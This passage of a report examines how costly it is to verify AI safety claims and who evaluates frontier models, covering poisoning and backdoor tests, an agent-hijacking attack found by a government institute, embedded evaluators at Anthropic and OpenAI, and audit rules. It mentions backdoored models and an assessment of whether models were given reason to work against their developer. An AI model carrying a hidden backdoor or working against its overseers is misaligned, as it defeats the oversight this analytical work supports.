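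Tests with a clear outcome, such as whether an agent sent an email, are cheaper to judge. But someone has to build a realistic setting first, and Rando and colleagues say the cost of adding new tasks limits the best tests of this kind.

### Retraining

Claims about poisoning and backdoors are the most expensive to check. In a poisoning attack, someone slips harmful examples into a model's training data. The aim may be to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

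Suppose researchers claim that their data filter prevents backdoors in large language models. To test this, a critic would train one model on poisoned data with the filter, to see whether the backdoor survives, and another without it, to confirm that the poison works. The critic would also train two models on clean data, with and without the filter, to see what else the filter changes. Rando and colleagues say that a single training run can cost millions of dollars. At an assumed $5 million each, the four runs would cost $20 million. Four runs would cost $40 for a small image classifier that trains in five hours on the $2-an-hour processor assumed earlier.

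Cheaper tests of poisoning are less conclusive. Developers train a language model first on a vast amount of text and then on smaller, curated sets, and the later training can overwrite the effects of earlier poisoning. A critic who adds the poison only at the later stage is therefore testing a different attack. Results from a smaller model also may not apply to a large one.

Publishing the weights wouldn't solve this problem, because they come from one training run and the critic needs several. Backdoor research resembles the cancer replications in this respect, since better access would not have made the tumors grow faster.

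Testing two other kinds of claim involves the same expense. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The cleanest test is to retrain the model without that text and compare the two versions, which researchers have done for small image classifiers but can't practically do for large language models. In unlearning, developers try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, such as biological weapons. The natural comparison is with a model trained without that material, which somebody would have to train.

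Some developers claim that their safeguards still work after an attacker retrains the model. Testing this is much cheaper, because the critic only has to adjust the released weights. But according to Rando and colleagues, searching over weights often involves 1,000 times as many dimensions as searching over inputs, and the critic has more settings to choose. An attack may therefore fail only because the critic chose poor settings.

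### Who tests now

Companies do much of the testing of their own models and have occasionally tested each other's. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's public models. Both had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models for these tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each found some weaknesses in the other's models. Outsiders could query the same models, but not with the safeguards relaxed, and both companies had released newer models by the time they published.

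Government institutes test frontier models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Early access helped the center's team understand how the system worked. The team found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let someone control the computer the agent was using. An outsider without early access or the time to keep going might have stopped at the first conclusion. The public account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that the partnership worked.

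The third group is small outside evaluators, mostly nonprofits. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens. It can therefore pay salaries without the companies' money, but it still depends on them for permission and for at least some of the queries.

### Evaluators inside the companies

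In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it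 agrees with the removal.

Anthropic had earlier named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should serve as a company's embedded evaluator while doing other significant business with it.

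OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. METR is examining alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analyzing the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish.

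Apollo Research, the fourth, has the most detailed public terms. It is sending six people for four months to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to work against the company. If all six work full time, they will spend about 4,100 hours, worth roughly $410,000 at $100 an hour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's rules for its two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

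These terms fall short of Altman's promise. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI approves the members of several teams and chooses which employees some of them may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

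### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. Each agreed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator check whether its internal controls work. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and public descriptions of the accord mention no duty to publish the findings.

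In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027, which leaves the auditors little time to test anything before the first meeting.

Illinois will require outside audits of some AI developers starting in 2028, under a law its governor signed in July 2026. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain computing threshold. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), each developer must hire a competent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

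The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. It also bars any auditor that has a financial interest in the developer, or in which the developer has one, though it is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, but a developer can make them work on its premises and stop them from copying documents or taking notes. A second auditor might therefore have to visit the company to retrace the first one's work.

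The law mainly requires a company to follow its own published safety framework and the act's other rules. A company could pass the audit with a safeguard that a skilled attacker would break, if it had tested and described the safeguard as it said it would. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do these audits. Both may be right, since an accounting firm can more easily check whether a company followed its procedures than whether its model is safe.

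The arrangements compare with an ordinary re-attack as follows:

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who may publish | Who could rerun the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-attack on a released defense | Testers pick themselves | Anyone | Anyone |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, with limited redactions | Someone Anthropic gives similar access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Apollo, with redactions and limits on using interviews | Someone OpenAI gives similar access |
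| White House accord | Each company | Not specified in public descriptions | Another auditor the company admits |
| Illinois law | Each company | The company, which must publish a redacted report | Another auditor the company hires |

### Appointed testers or an open contest

Appointed testers can answer questions that outsiders can't investigate. Apollo will get training data, unreleased models and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It can also avoid part of the cost of retraining by studying a run that OpenAI has already paid for. However, it won't have a matching run with one thing changed for comparison. Employees can point evaluators to problems the evaluators would have missed. If an appointed tester finds a dangerous jailbreak, the company can fix it before many people know how it works.

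Appointed testers have also publicly criticized the companies that gave them access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that models might automate AI research. It concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, it found that a survey of how staff used the model was weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR was disputing an argument rather than breaking a safeguard, but the review shows that evaluators who depend on a company for access sometimes still criticize it publicly.

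The companies still have a lot of influence. They decide whether to invite an evaluator back, and an investigation can succeed or fail depending on whether a few employees talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which could make interviews less useful.

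There are also few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he preferred six researchers to none. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

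An open contest makes up for its testers' shallow access by having more of them. Suppose each of six appointed testers has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, while each of 100 outsiders has a 3% chance. If they all work independently, the chance that at least one tester finds it is 88% for the six and 95% for the outsiders. The six probably do worse, because colleagues tend to share ideas and overlook the same things. But if the flaw shows only in the training records, the outsiders cannot find it. The two approaches find different problems, so a company that appoints evaluators still has reason to let outsiders attack its products.

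Neither approach has secure funding. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, which would make them more independent but limit how many people they could send. Illinois will let a state agency charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. A similar fee could pay for auditors whom the companies don't choose and for outsiders' queries, though the outsiders would still need the companies' permission to send them.
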